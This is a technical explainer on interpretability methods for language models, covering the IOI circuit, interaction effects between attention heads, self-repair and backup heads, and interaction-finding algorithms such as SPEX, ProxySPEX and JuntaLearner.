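In the indirect object identification (IOI) task, the model should complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Wang and colleagues scored the model by its logit difference, the logit of the correct name minus that of the other name. The logit difference averaged 3.56, and the model preferred the correct name 99.3% of the time. Their corrupted prompts used the same sentence patterns with three unrelated names, so no name occurred twice.

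Starting at the output, they worked backwards to find which heads affected the logits directly, then which heads affected those, and so on. The resulting circuit has 26 heads, which carry out a three-step algorithm:

1. Three duplicate-token heads detect that "John" has appeared before. Two previous-token heads and four induction heads provide the same information by another route.
2. Four S-inhibition heads ("S" stands for the subject, John) pass this on and steer later heads away from "John".
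3. Three name mover heads attend to the remaining name, "Mary", and copy it to the output.

Two negative name movers do the reverse of the third step by lowering the logit of the name they attend to. The other eight heads are backup name movers, which Wang and colleagues found only because they removed several heads at once.

They then replaced every head outside the circuit with its average activation on the corrupted prompts, and the circuit kept 87% of the logit difference. But an incomplete circuit can pass this test. If a model contained two identical circuits joined by an OR, for example, either one alone would pass. They therefore also required the circuit and the whole model to respond similarly when they removed the same heads from each. The circuit passed when they removed random sets of heads or whole classes of heads. But when they searched for the worst set, they found one for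 which the two responses differed by 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference.

### How far the two scores disagree

For subject–verb agreement, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.996 between NIE and PIE, so the two scores give almost the same ranking of components. For IOI with substantially different prompts, the correlation was 0.509. In GPT-2 medium it was only 0.15, so the two rankings had very little in common.

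They also examined small transformers built with Tracr, a compiler that turns a human-written program into transformer weights. Of 129 compiled programs, 99 showed almost no interaction, so a bypass makes interactions possible but doesn't by itself make them large. The comparison can't show whether training creates interactions, because the compiled programs are also much simpler than what a language model learns.

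On 1,000 pairs of IOI prompts, individual heads behaved as follows (L9H9 is head 9 in layer 9, counting from zero, and the ranks are out of 144 heads):

| Head | Role | PIE | NIE | INT | PIE rank | NIE rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 | Name mover | +2.58 | +0.29 | −2.28 | 1 | 12 |
| L9H6 | Name mover | +1.09 | −0.47 | −1.56 | 2 | 142 |
| L10H10 | Backup name mover | +0.48 | +0.11 | −0.37 | 4 | 20 |
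| L8H6 | S-inhibition | −0.02 | +1.21 | +1.24 | 133 | 1 |
| L5H5 | Induction | +0.02 | +1.08 | +1.06 | 19 | 2 |
| L4H11 | Previous token | 0.00 | +0.45 | +0.45 | 62 | 7 |
| L10H7 | Negative name mover | −1.61 | −1.25 | +0.37 | 144 | 144 |

L9H6 is one of the three heads that copy the answer to the output, but it ranks near the bottom by NIE, among the heads that do the most harm. Replacing its output in a clean run improves the model's answer. A researcher who kept only the top 26 heads by NIE would discard it.

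PIE has the opposite fault. It ranks all three name movers at the top, because their clean output contains "Mary" and will raise the "Mary" logit in almost any run. But it gives almost no credit to the heads that detect the repeated name. The corrupted prompt has no repeated name and doesn't contain "Mary", so restoring a signal about where "John" was repeated can't help the later heads produce "Mary". PIE puts only one of the nine duplicate-token, induction and previous-token heads (L5H5) in the top 26, while NIE puts all nine there.

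Milder corruption makes the scores agree but doesn't make them more informative. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues used symmetric token replacement, which swaps words for similar ones, INT nearly vanished and the two rankings almost matched. But all four induction heads then fell outside the top 26 by NIE, including L5H5, which ranks second when the replacements are unrelated names.

A head's PIE also varies a lot between prompts. For 22 of the 26 circuit heads, the standard deviation of PIE across prompt pairs is larger than the absolute value of its average. The averages are precise because there are 1,000 pairs, but a head's PIE on any one prompt could be very different from its average.

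### Removing several components

INT describes how a component interacts with its bypass as a whole. To find out how particular components interact with one another, Vaidyanathan and colleagues noise several at once. Let Y(C) be the output of a clean run in which every component in the set C takes its corrupted value, and let Y(∅) be the output of the clean run. Then

Y(∅) − Y(C) = Σ NIE(M) + Σ xINT(T)

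The first sum runs over the single components M in C, and the second over every subset T of two or more. For a pair,

xINT(A, B) = Y({A}) + Y({B}) − Y({A, B}) − Y(∅)

xINT is A's effect once B is gone minus A's effect while B is in place. It is positive for an OR and negative for an AND, the opposite of INT. In an OR, removing either component alone doesn't change the output, but removing both changes it by 1, so xINT is +1. In an AND, removing either component alone changes the output by 1, and removing both also changes it by 1, so xINT is −1.

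A set of n components has 2ⁿ − n − 1 interaction terms, or about 67 million for the 26 heads of the IOI circuit.

Because the 26 heads in the circuit interact with the 118 outside it, noising all 144 heads lowered the logit difference by less (3.68 on average) than noising the circuit alone (4.75). The model did better with no working heads than with only the 118 outside the circuit. This was true of 860 of the 1,000 prompt pairs, so a few odd prompts cannot explain it.

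Noising only the 118 outside heads lowered the logit difference by 1.44, and the interaction between the two groups was −2.52. The three terms add up to the total:

4.75 + 1.44 − 2.52 = 3.67

which matches 3.68 except for rounding. So the outside heads add 1.44 to the logit difference when the circuit is working and subtract 1.08 from it when the circuit is not. Nobody could give them a single correct score, because even the direction of their effect depends on the circuit.

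This also complicates faithfulness tests. When researchers patch everything outside a circuit, the behaviour lost is the NIE of the outside components as a group, so it measures their effect only while the circuit is intact.

Smaller sets give more interpretable results. All 36 pairs of an S-inhibition head with a duplicate-token, induction or previous-token head have a negative xINT. This is expected of parts that work in series, because removing an S-inhibition head makes the information sent to it less useful. All eight pairs of an S-inhibition head with a negative name mover have a positive xINT. For example, removing L8H6 shrinks the NIE of L10H7 from −1.25 to −0.62, so about half of the harm that L10H7 does depends on L8H6.

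Cross-interactions can also reveal structure that single scores miss. Earlier researchers studied how GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year, and described its early MLPs mostly as a chain in which each relies on those before it. In a pure chain, every xINT should be negative. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found positive values for MLP2 with both MLP1 and MLP3, which suggests that their functions overlap. Removing MLP1 lowered the score by 0.374 and removing MLP2 lowered it by 0.517, but removing both lowered it by 1.107, more than the two separate drops combined.

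### Backup heads and self-repair

Researchers first noticed the problem through components with overlapping functions. When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers from GPT-2 small, they expected the model to fail, but the logit difference dropped by only 5%. They searched again for heads that directly affected the output and found that other heads were now supplying the name. They picked the eight with the largest direct effects and called them backup name movers.

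Wang and colleagues guessed that the cause was dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network and so encourages it to develop backups. Researchers at Google DeepMind ruled this out as a general explanation in *The Hydra Effect*. They studied a 7-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla trained without dropout, and replaced the output of one attention layer at a time while the model completed factual statements. A later attention layer often contributed more to the correct answer in response. Late MLPs, which normally lower the logit of the model's top choice, lowered it less when the output of the attention layer promoting that choice was replaced. These responses were strongest in the middle layers, where they made up for about 70% of the lost contribution.

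It is puzzling that training would produce backup components, since no layer fails in normal use. The DeepMind researchers conjecture that training updates may occasionally break a component, which would favor backups in the same way dropout does.

Later studies found several mechanisms of self-repair. *Copy Suppression* (2023) examined the two negative name movers in GPT-2 small, which lower the logit of names that the model is already about to predict. When the name movers are removed, these two heads have less to suppress. The paper attributes 39% of the self-repair in the IOI task to them, and finds that the backup heads work differently, by attending more to the correct name. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) reports self-repair after single heads are removed, in models of different sizes and families, on ordinary text as well as on special tasks. The repair is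 imperfect, so removing a head usually still does some damage.

In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) used self-repair to find backups. Ablation means removing a component, for instance by setting its output to zero. They prove that, in the intact model, a completely dormant backup can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant component by its activation, its gradient and the effect of removing it. They therefore measure the effect of removing each head with the main heads in place and again without them, then rank the heads by how much the effect grows. This increase combines a head's interactions of every order with the main heads, but it takes only two measurements per head.

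On the IOI task, a randomly chosen backup head ranked above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. Removing three other heads instead of the name movers, matched for damage and depth, reduced the 94% to 40%. To check that the backups do the repairing, Gong and colleagues removed the name movers while holding the backups at their normal outputs, and the logit difference fell by a further 0.57. The method was less impressive across twelve further tests, where its ranking agreed with a direct measure of repair in eleven but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. Researchers must also know in advance which main heads to remove.

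Some of the eight heads may not be backups. Wang and colleagues chose them for their effect after the name movers were removed, but a head that was equally active beforehand would also pass that test. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that three of the heads, L10H10, L10H1 and L9H0, have about the same effect whether or not the name movers are present, so they look more like weak name movers that were already active. Two others do behave like backups. Removing the name movers raises the NIE of L10H2 from 0.05 to 0.31, and L11H2 switches from hurting the model (−0.36) to helping it (+0.24).

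### A response that was there before the damage

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that many of the parts that compensate for a removed component already oppose it in normal operation. In their account, removing the component only takes away what those parts were opposing, so nothing needs to switch on when it fails, although words like "backup" and "repair" suggest that something does.

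An ordinary ablation can't distinguish a switch from a gradual response, because it compares only two states. Ahmad and colleagues therefore varied the strength of the main component's signal. They asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true, using pairs of statements that differ in one fact. In each model, one or two neurons, which they call the core, carried slightly more than half of the verdict. They expressed each value v of a core neuron as a dose:

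λ = 2(m − v) / Δ

Here m is the midpoint between the neuron's activations on the two statements, and Δ is its activation on the other statement minus its activation on the current one. A dose of 1 leaves the activation unchanged, 0 removes the difference between true and false, and −1 replaces the activation with the one from the other statement.

On this scale, the dose from a standard ablation varies considerably. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a neuron's activation is 5 on the true statement and 3 on the false one. Setting it to zero while the model processes the true statement gives a dose of −4, well beyond a full reversal. If the activations are 5 and 1, the dose is −1.5. A researcher who zeroes the neuron on many prompts therefore averages over a range of doses they did not choose.

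Between doses of −1 and 1, the contribution of a later unit r to the correct verdict was close to a straight line:

E_r(λ) = own_r + γ_r·λ

The slope γ_r also measures interaction, since it shows how r's effect depends on the state of the core. Of 81 units that the core could influence, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. In 52 of these the slope was negative, so the unit contributed more as the core's signal weakened. One neuron in Gemma's model lowered the margin for the correct verdict by 2.1 in normal operation, but raised it by 3.9 once Ahmad and colleagues had weakened and then reversed the core. Lines fitted to three doses predicted the results at two intermediate doses fairly well.

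This fits the approximately linear responses in *The Hydra Effect* and can also fit backups that appear dormant. If own_r and γ_r cancel at a dose of 1, the unit contributes nothing in a normal run but still follows the same line as the others. Gong and colleagues also saw the backups' response grow as they removed more of the name movers, which a gradual response explains more easily than a single switch does.

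Still, most smooth curves look fairly straight over a short range, and the responses levelled off beyond a full reversal. Ahmad and colleagues selected the units because their weights promote or suppress words related to truth, so the 52 to 16 split between negative and positive slopes may not hold for other units. In their check on the IOI circuit, seven of the ten heads they could test followed the law, all with negative slopes. This evidence is encouraging but incomplete, and it is too early to say that all self-repair has this one explanation.

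### Keeping the interaction

When components interact, a component's contribution has no single value, so a disagreement between NIE and PIE doesn't mean that one is wrong. NIE estimates the damage if a component fails while the rest of the model works, which helps in deciding what can safely be removed. PIE estimates what the component can restore when the rest of the model has the wrong information.

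Averaging the scores removes the only information that distinguishes the OR from the AND. The average is 0.5 for both, although either component can substitute for the other in the OR, and both are needed in the AND.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues therefore propose reporting the interaction as a diagnostic. A large INT is a sign that a conclusion depends on the choice of prompts, and a large cross-interaction is a sign that ranking components one at a time may miss part of the mechanism. INT also takes little compute, because all components share the clean and corrupted runs and each one adds only a noised run and a denoised run. The corrupted value must come from a real input, because replacing an activation with an average leaves no corrupted run in which to measure PIE.

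The sign of INT is harder to interpret than its size. INT is negative for L10H10, L10H1 and L9H0, which barely respond when the name movers are removed, so a negative value doesn't establish that a head is a backup for the name movers. The heads that detect the repeated name and the negative name movers both typically have a positive INT, even though the two groups have opposite effects on the task. Vaidyanathan and colleagues could tell these groups apart because Wang and colleagues had already worked out what the heads do, and they acknowledge that INT will be difficult to interpret in models where functions are spread more widely across components.

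Measuring effects only at the output can also miss parts of a circuit. In Mueller's example, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. Ducking depends on the boulder and survival depends on ducking, but survival doesn't depend on the boulder, since the hiker would have lived without it. A component can likewise affect a second component that matters to the output while having no net effect on the output itself. Marks and colleagues' circuit for continuing numbered lists in Pythia-70M contained a "next number" feature but none of the features that cause it to activate. When Mueller measured effects on that feature's activation instead of on the model's output, he found that features for single numbers, lists of numbers and increasing sequences contribute to it. The resulting circuit is larger and includes features for citation formats that may reflect only the text used in the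 test.

Testing pairs of components would not catch every backup. If any one of three components is enough to produce the output, removing one or two of them changes nothing, so every NIE and every pairwise xINT is zero. Only removing all three changes the output. Algorithms such as JuntaLearner aim to find important combinations like this one without testing every possible combination.

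## Whether interactions can be found without testing every combination

A model with 1,000 components has 166,167,000 sets of three, too many to remove one by one in search of three components that back each other up. But if most combinations have no effect of their own, a single experiment can test many of them at once, and the search can take few experiments. The number needed depends on whether researchers can choose their tests and on what they assume about the interactions.

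### Two ways to write down interactions

The toy function y = x₁ + x₂ + 4·x₁·x₂ is a sum of products, which mathematicians call the Möbius form. The Fourier form replaces each input with a sign sᵢ, which is +1 when the input is off and −1 when it is on:

y = 2 − 1.5·s₁ − 1.5·s₂ + s₁·s₂

The Fourier coefficient of a set T, written F(T), is the average of y times the product of the signs in T, taken over all input settings. Switching input i on changes y by −2·F({i}) on average, which is 3 for each input here, as before. The squared coefficients, excluding the constant, add up to the variance of y. Here they are 2.25, 2.25 and 1, so the single inputs account for 4.5 of 5.5, or 82%, as before.

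With three inputs, there are eight coefficients. The table lists them for AND, which is 1 only when all three inputs are on, and for parity, which is 1 when an odd number are on.

| Subset | AND, Möbius | AND, Fourier | Parity, Möbius | Parity, Fourier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (the constant) | 0 | 1/8 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Each single input | 0 | −1/8 | 1 | 0 |
| Each pair | 0 | 1/8 | −2 | 0 |
| All three | 1 | −1/8 | 4 | −1/2 |

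Whether a function has few interactions can depend on whether researchers write it in Möbius or Fourier form. The AND of three binary inputs has one nonzero Möbius coefficient and eight nonzero Fourier coefficients, while the parity of those inputs has seven Möbius coefficients and two Fourier coefficients.

The zeros in the last column show that ranking components by their average effects can miss ones that matter. Switching on one input of a parity function raises the output in half the settings and lowers it in the other half, so the average effect is zero. The average interaction of every pair is also zero. All three inputs matter, but a researcher who averages over random settings will detect their effect only by examining all three together.

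Researchers can convert one form into the other:

Möbius coefficient of T = (−2)^|T| · Σ F(S), summing over every S that contains T

For the pair in the toy function, this gives 4 × 1 = 4. The power of two makes the Möbius form sensitive to noise, since an error of 0.01 in a five-way Fourier coefficient becomes an error of 0.32. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) therefore searches for interactions in Fourier form and converts the results to Möbius form afterwards.

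### Finding three inputs among a thousand

A function of n inputs that depends on at most k of them is called a k-junta. If the relevant inputs are three out of 1,000, a researcher who can set all the inputs at will can find them as follows:

1. Pick two random settings of the 1,000 inputs and compare the outputs. If they are the same, try another pair.
2. Once the outputs differ, take the first setting and change half of the inputs on which the two disagree to their values in the second. The new output must differ from at least one of the two original outputs. Keep that pair, which disagrees on only half as many inputs.
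3. Repeat the halving until the two settings disagree on a single input. That input must be relevant, because changing it alone changes the output.
4. Start again with random pairs that agree on the inputs already found, so that any new difference comes from another input.

The halving takes at most ten tests for each relevant input, because 2¹⁰ is slightly more than 1,000. In the first step, if a relevant input has not yet been found, a random pair gives different outputs with a probability of at least 1/2ᵏ, or one in eight for k = 3. Fifty pairs would all give matching outputs only about 0.1% of the time. Three rounds therefore take at most 300 tests on random pairs and 30 on halving, and eight more tests give the output for every setting of the three inputs. The total is at most 338 tests, compared with 166 million for testing every set of three inputs.

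In general, the number of tests grows with k·log₂ n, plus a term of roughly k·2ᵏ that doesn't depend on n. A million inputs would need only about 30 more tests than a thousand. The method also works on parity, because it detects individual changes in the output instead of averaging them.

The problem is much harder for someone who has to make do with random examples. Mossel, O’Donnell and Servedio (2003), in *Learning Juntas*, consider a learner who sees the outputs for randomly chosen inputs but can't choose any. Trying every set of k inputs takes a time of roughly nᵏ. They reduce this to about n^(0.704k) by combining two methods:

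- The first estimates Fourier coefficients, starting with the smallest sets, and stops at the first one that isn't zero. Every input in that set must be relevant. On parity, this method has to work its way up to the full set.
- The second writes the function as a sum of products in arithmetic modulo 2, where 1 + 1 = 0, and solves for the terms as a system of linear equations. In this arithmetic, parity is simply the sum of the inputs, so it is one of the easiest cases.

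Mossel and colleagues prove that a function whose Fourier coefficients are zero for all small sets must have a fairly simple form modulo 2, so at least one of the methods always finds a relevant input without a full search. With ten relevant inputs out of 1,000, this reduces the search from roughly 10³⁰ steps to 10²¹, which is still too many to be practical. Later algorithms have lowered the exponent on the total number of inputs to about 0.6k, where k is the number of relevant inputs.

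They also describe the problem as "too easy" when the learner can choose the inputs, and provably hard when it can only obtain estimates of averages. *Multiple Random Oracles Are Better Than One* (2008) adds that, according to the same work, the problem is also easy in the random-walk model, where each example is a small random change to the one before. The advantage seems to come from comparing closely related inputs, as activation patching does. Researchers who only correlate activations with outputs over a large collection of text lose that advantage.

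A neural network is not a junta, because nearly every attention head has some effect on the output, and the halving method doesn't distinguish large effects from small ones. Suppose two settings differ in 500 components, each of which adds 0.002 to the output. The total difference is 1, which looks important, but nine rounds of halving lead to a single component with an effect of 0.002. A practical method has to find a few large effects among many small ones.

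### SPEX: mixing interactions on purpose

SPEX explains a model's output on one particular text by masking its words. Each of the n words is an on–off input, which is on if the word stays and off if a placeholder replaces it. The output might be the logit for "positive" when a model classifies film reviews. The same mathematics would apply to attention heads. Kang and colleagues assume that only a few Fourier coefficients are large (sparsity) and that these involve few words (low order). The method has four steps:

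1. **Group the words.** SPEX links each word at random to about half of eight master switches. A word stays in the text if an odd number of its switches are on. The 256 settings of the switches give 256 masked versions of the text, and the model processes them all.
2. **Compute 256 sums.** Treating the output as a function of the eight switches gives 256 Fourier coefficients. Each is the sum of a huge number of the coefficients for the original words. This is the aliasing that gave x₃ a false effect in the four-run experiment, but here it is deliberate. If few of the original coefficients are large, most sums should contain at most one of them.
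3. **Identify the words.** SPEX repeats the 256 tests with a fixed set of words flipped, so that masked words in the set return and the others disappear. A coefficient changes sign if its interaction contains an odd number of the flipped words. Flipping one word at a time would reveal the members of an interaction, but it would take n repeats. SPEX instead takes its patterns from an error-correcting code, which can identify up to five words from about 5·log₂ n repeats. If the interaction is smaller than that, the code also tolerates a few wrong signs.
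4. **Subtract and repeat.** SPEX does all this with three different random groupings. When it identifies an interaction in one grouping, it subtracts it from the sums in the others, which may leave another large coefficient on its own.

The number of model calls is about 3 × 256 × 5·log₂ n for n words. That is roughly 25,000 calls for 100 words and 38,000 for 1,000 words, even though 1,000 words contain more than 8 trillion sets of five. Kang and colleagues then used the recovered coefficients to predict the model's output on 10,000 new random masks, and measured the result with R², the share of the output's variance that the predictions explain. On long texts, SPEX did up to 20% better than methods that score each word separately.

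In one example, a model answered a question about a set of articles containing 128 sentences. Human annotators had marked three sentences as necessary for the answer, and the strongest three-way interaction SPEX found was among the same three. This is encouraging, though the model could have answered correctly using other sentences.

A better test is whether an interaction predicts the effect of a new change. Kang and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini a version of the trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the five people on the track, so there is no reason to pull the lever. The model still gave the wrong answer 92% of the time. A method that scores words separately attributed the error to the two occurrences of "trolley", while SPEX found an interaction among "pulling", "lever" and those two occurrences. *Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs* (Butler, Kang and colleagues,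 2026) reports that replacing "trolley" with words such as "tram", the edit suggested by the separate scores, had little effect, but replacing all four words with synonyms brought the failure rate close to zero.

A random mask removes about half of the words, so the R² figures measure how well SPEX predicts the model's behaviour on texts with that much missing. Asiaee's point about disturbance applies here too, because an explanation that is accurate with half the words missing may not be the best one when only a few are.

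### ProxySPEX: searching with decision trees

Tens of thousands of calls per text require a lot of computation for a large model. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reaches the same accuracy with about a tenth as many calls by also assuming hierarchy, which means that if a large interaction involves several inputs, smaller sets of those inputs usually have large coefficients too. This resembles the effect heredity that Li measured in factorial experiments.

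They checked the assumption on 20 examples from two tasks, classifying reviews and matching images to captions. When they left out one member at a time from each of the largest interactions, the remaining set was among the largest coefficients more than 80% of the time.

ProxySPEX then works as follows:

1. It masks the input at random and records the model's output each time. Butler and colleagues use between 2·n·log₂ n and 8·n·log₂ n masks, or about 1,300 to 5,300 for 100 inputs.
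2. It fits gradient-boosted trees to these results. A decision tree makes a prediction by asking about one input after another, and each new tree in the series corrects the errors of the earlier ones.
3. It computes the Fourier coefficients of the trees exactly, which needs no further calls to the model.
4. It keeps the largest coefficients. About 200 were enough in the two tasks they examined.

The third step is simple because each question in a tree has only two answers. Suppose a tree asks about input i, and a set S has the coefficient L in the branch where i is off and R in the branch where it is on. In the combined tree, S has the coefficient (L + R)/2, and S with i added has (L − R)/2. Applying these two rules upward from the leaves, where the prediction is constant, gives every coefficient.

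Trees find hierarchical interactions easily because they split on one variable at a time. In x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃, splitting on x₁ already improves the prediction. The effect of x₂ is then clear in the branch where x₁ is on, and the effect of x₃ becomes clear after a split on x₂. With parity, no first split helps, because the average output is the same in both branches whichever variable is used. Butler and colleagues confirmed this weakness when trees did poorly on an artificial function made of ten random five-way interactions and no smaller ones.

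On four datasets, the R² of ProxySPEX was about 15% to 25% higher than that of a linear model that scores each input separately. The linear model stopped improving as Butler and colleagues added more masks, but ProxySPEX did not. We would expect this if interactions account for a real part of the output.

They also applied ProxySPEX to attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using multiple-choice questions about American history. They took three neighbouring layers at a time, which together have 96 heads, and set the outputs of 5,000 random subsets of those heads to zero. Measuring the model's accuracy on 120 questions for every subset took about two and a half hours on one GPU. Testing all 142,880 possible sets of three heads would have taken nearly three days.

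The researchers then used the results to decide which heads to remove and tested the smaller models on the remaining 111 questions. The models chosen by ProxySPEX were more accurate than those chosen by the linear model or by taking the best of 5,000 random subsets. In the early layers, the heads' separate effects explained most of the results. Interactions mattered more in the later layers, especially between heads in the same layer.

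With only 111 test questions, a score of 70% has a standard error of about 4 percentage points, so small differences between the methods mean little. The experiment also creates some interaction within each layer, because Butler and colleagues compensated for removed heads by scaling up the remaining heads in the same layer. They did this in every layer, so it wouldn't obviously explain why interactions became more important in later layers. They checked for hierarchy using words and image patches, so we don't know whether heads have the same structure.

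### JuntaLearner: sampling sets of heads

In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) designed JuntaLearner to handle self-repair. It searches for the heads behind a whole task rather than the interactions on one text.

One approach borrows an idea from philosophical work on causation. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it. Without her throw, Billy's rock would have broken the bottle anyway, so comparing the outcomes with and without her throw does not identify it as a cause. But Billy's rock never actually hit the bottle. If we hold that fact fixed, the bottle stays intact without Suzy's throw, so her throw counts as a cause.

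The fact held fixed is called a witness. In a network, the witnesses are downstream components that researchers pin to their values from the original run. For a set of components M and witnesses W, the NIE becomes

NIE(M; W) = Y(a, M(a), W(a)) − Y(a, M(a′), W(a))

where a is the clean input and a′ the corrupted one, as before. In the IOI circuit, ordinary noising gives the name movers a score of 0.14 and their backups a score of 0.74, because the backups take over when the name movers fail. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues include witnesses, the name movers score 1.16 and the backups 0.60.

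Pinning a backup to its clean value helps only if the backup was inactive to begin with. If both components of an OR are already on, pinning one leaves it on, so removing the other still changes nothing. Some of the supposed backups in the IOI circuit appear to be normally active, so pinning them as witnesses may not reveal every effect they hide. Removing both components together does reveal their joint effect, so JuntaLearner also tests sets of components.

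Researchers rarely know which components to remove together or which to pin, so the method learns which sets have large effects:

1. Every head starts with the same trainable score.
2. At each step, the method adds random noise to the scores and selects the k highest heads. It does this several times to get several sets.
3. It patches each set to its corrupted values and measures the NIE. It can also pin some or all of the heads downstream.
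4. A backward pass estimates how the result would change if each head were more likely to be selected, and the method adjusts the scores accordingly.
5. Once the leading heads stop changing, or the time for that stage runs out, it reduces k. A typical run on GPT-2 small went from 20 heads to 10, 6, 3 and finally 1.

The final ranking comes from the adjustments recorded throughout training, because the last scores do not reliably reflect the size of each head's effect.

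Starting with large sets helps the method find redundant groups, such as three heads that can each stand in for the other two. A random set of 20 out of 144 heads contains all three about once in 430 draws, and a set of 72 contains them about once in 8. But removing 72 heads may destroy the behaviour for many other reasons, so the method needs the smaller sets to identify the heads responsible.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested JuntaLearner on five tasks in GPT-2 small, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Besides faithfulness, they measured "kill", the share of the behaviour lost when they patched the circuit itself, and "net", which is kill minus the average damage to the model's other tasks. They averaged each measure over circuits of different sizes, giving more weight to small ones.

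| Method | Kill | Faithfulness | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| JuntaLearner, best settings for each task and measure | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| JuntaLearner, one setting for each model | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| NIE of each head | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| Gradient estimate of each head's effect | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Matryoshka attribution | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.36 |

(Matryoshka attribution is another trained method, which patches everything outside a circuit instead of the circuit itself.)

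The fairest comparison is between the second and third rows, which are almost identical. The first row looks better partly because Vaidyanathan and colleagues chose the best of many settings using the same scores that the table reports. On average, then, accounting for interactions produced circuits hardly better than those from exact scores for single heads. On GPT-2 small, several methods scored within a few hundredths of one another, but on Llama-3.1-8B the single setting beat the other methods on all three measures when averaged over the tasks.

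The witnesses were less useful than the IOI example suggests. Pinning all the eligible heads lowered all three measures on GPT-2 and Llama. On Qwen3 it improved net but reduced kill and faithfulness, and none of the single settings in the table uses witnesses. Shrinking the sets seems to have helped more. A statistical model fitted to all the training runs predicted that shrinking would score better than training on single heads throughout, on every measure and every model. But each predicted gain was smaller than one standard deviation of the statistical model's uncertainty, so this evidence is fairly weak.

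JuntaLearner's speed advantage is clearer on large models. Scoring every head exactly takes one run per head for each pair of prompts, so the time grows with the number of heads. JuntaLearner runs a fixed number of steps however many heads there are. On the slowest task in Llama-3.1-8B, which has 1,024 heads, it took about 15 minutes, compared with 97 minutes for exact scoring. On the two smaller models, it was two to eight times slower than exact scoring. A fixed number of steps does not guarantee a good answer, though, and much larger models may need more.

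### Hard problems and easy cases

In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) examine how hard such searches are in principle. They note that researchers use heuristics to find circuits without understanding the complexity of the problems they are trying to solve. In an earlier paper, *Resource demands of an implementationist approach to cognition*, Adolfi and van Rooij (2023) prove that understanding circuits remains computationally hard even if many practical obstacles disappear. They also prove that the task is inapproximable, so researchers cannot rely on a fast method to guarantee a nearly correct answer for every network.

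Finding interactions can be hard even with full access to a network's parameters. A neural network can compute any logical formula, so suppose one computes a formula over 100 on–off components and outputs 1 when the formula is true. Deciding whether any combination of components turns the output on is then the satisfiability problem. No known method solves this problem quickly for every formula, even when the whole formula is given, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

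This doesn't conflict with the success of SPEX or ProxySPEX. The hardness proofs concern methods that must work on every network, including those that encode difficult puzzles. The practical methods give up that guarantee and rely on structure that trained networks may happen to have:

| Method | What it assumes | Where it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated halving | Only k inputs have any effect, and researchers can set them all | Many small effects |
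| SPEX | Few large Fourier coefficients, each involving few inputs | Many coefficients of similar size |
| ProxySPEX | The same, plus hierarchy | Parity and other interactions without smaller parts |
| JuntaLearner | Few heads matter, and the sampled sets are often informative | Effects that need a combination it rarely draws |

Researchers can partly test these assumptions, so they don't have to prove in advance that the network meets them. If SPEX accurately predicts the outputs for new random masks, a short list of interactions describes the model's behaviour on most masks.

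Such tests can still miss a large interaction that random masks seldom trigger. Suppose a model's output jumps by 5 only when ten particular words are all present. A random mask keeps all ten in 1 case out of 1,024, so if the rest of the output has a variance of 1, the jump raises the variance by only about 0.024. An explanation that omitted the jump could still have an R² of nearly 0.98. But the original text contains all ten words, so the explanation would be wrong by 5 on the text it was supposed to explain. SPEX would probably also treat the jump as noise, because its Fourier form consists of 1,024 equally small coefficients, although its Möbius form is a single term. Masking one word at a time in the original text would find all ten words.

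## Whether the evidence singles out one explanation, and whether it needs to

An explanation that includes the ten-word jump and one that omits it would score almost equally well on random masks, so researchers can't use the score to choose between them. They also can't use it to work out how many other explanations would do just as well. Researchers can check every candidate explanation for a network with a handful of neurons, but nobody can count the candidates for a large model.

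### Every explanation of a tiny network

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* reports such a count for a network that computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is on. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each. The researchers looked for explanations in two ways, both similar to methods used on larger models.

They first ran every possible circuit, meaning a sub-network with the rest of the network deleted, and found 85 that still gave the right answer on all the test data. Then they tried to read each of these circuits as a set of logic gates. A reading sets a cut-off for every neuron, so that activations above it count as 1 and activations below it as 0. It also assigns the neuron a gate that produces those values from the neurons feeding into it. The 85 circuits had an average of 535.8 consistent readings each, or 45,543 in total.

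They also started from algorithms, choosing two logical formulas that compute XOR. They matched the intermediate steps of each formula to groups of neurons and tested the matches by swapping values between inputs. Counting nested versions of a mapping only once, they found 159 mappings for which the network and the formula gave the same output after every swap (a perfect IIA). Both formulas had such mappings, so the test did not single out either one.

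More than 45,000 explanations of six hidden neurons therefore passed, even though the search for readings didn't consider gates that span several neurons. But the explanations may be less varied than you would expect from their number. An appendix lists all 24 readings of one circuit in another XOR network, and their cut-offs show where the variety comes from.

Each first-layer neuron in that circuit has three activation levels, highest when both inputs are off, lower when one is on, and lowest when both are on. If the cut-off is below the middle level, the neuron is a NAND gate, which is 0 only when both inputs are on. If the cut-off is above the middle level, it is a NOR gate, which is 1 only when both inputs are off. Some of the ambiguity therefore comes from requiring the neuron to be a logic gate, since a three-valued variable that counts the inputs that are on would describe it without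 a cut-off.

Many of the 24 readings also agree about the value of every neuron on every input. If we count readings that agree in this way as one, only six remain. The duplicates differ only in what a gate would do with a combination of values that no input produces. In one reading, for example, the output is on whenever a second-layer neuron, R, is off. In another, it is on only when R is off and a neighbouring neuron, S, is on. Every input that turns R off also turns S on, so the two readings predict the same output for every input. They would disagree only if a researcher forced R and S off together.

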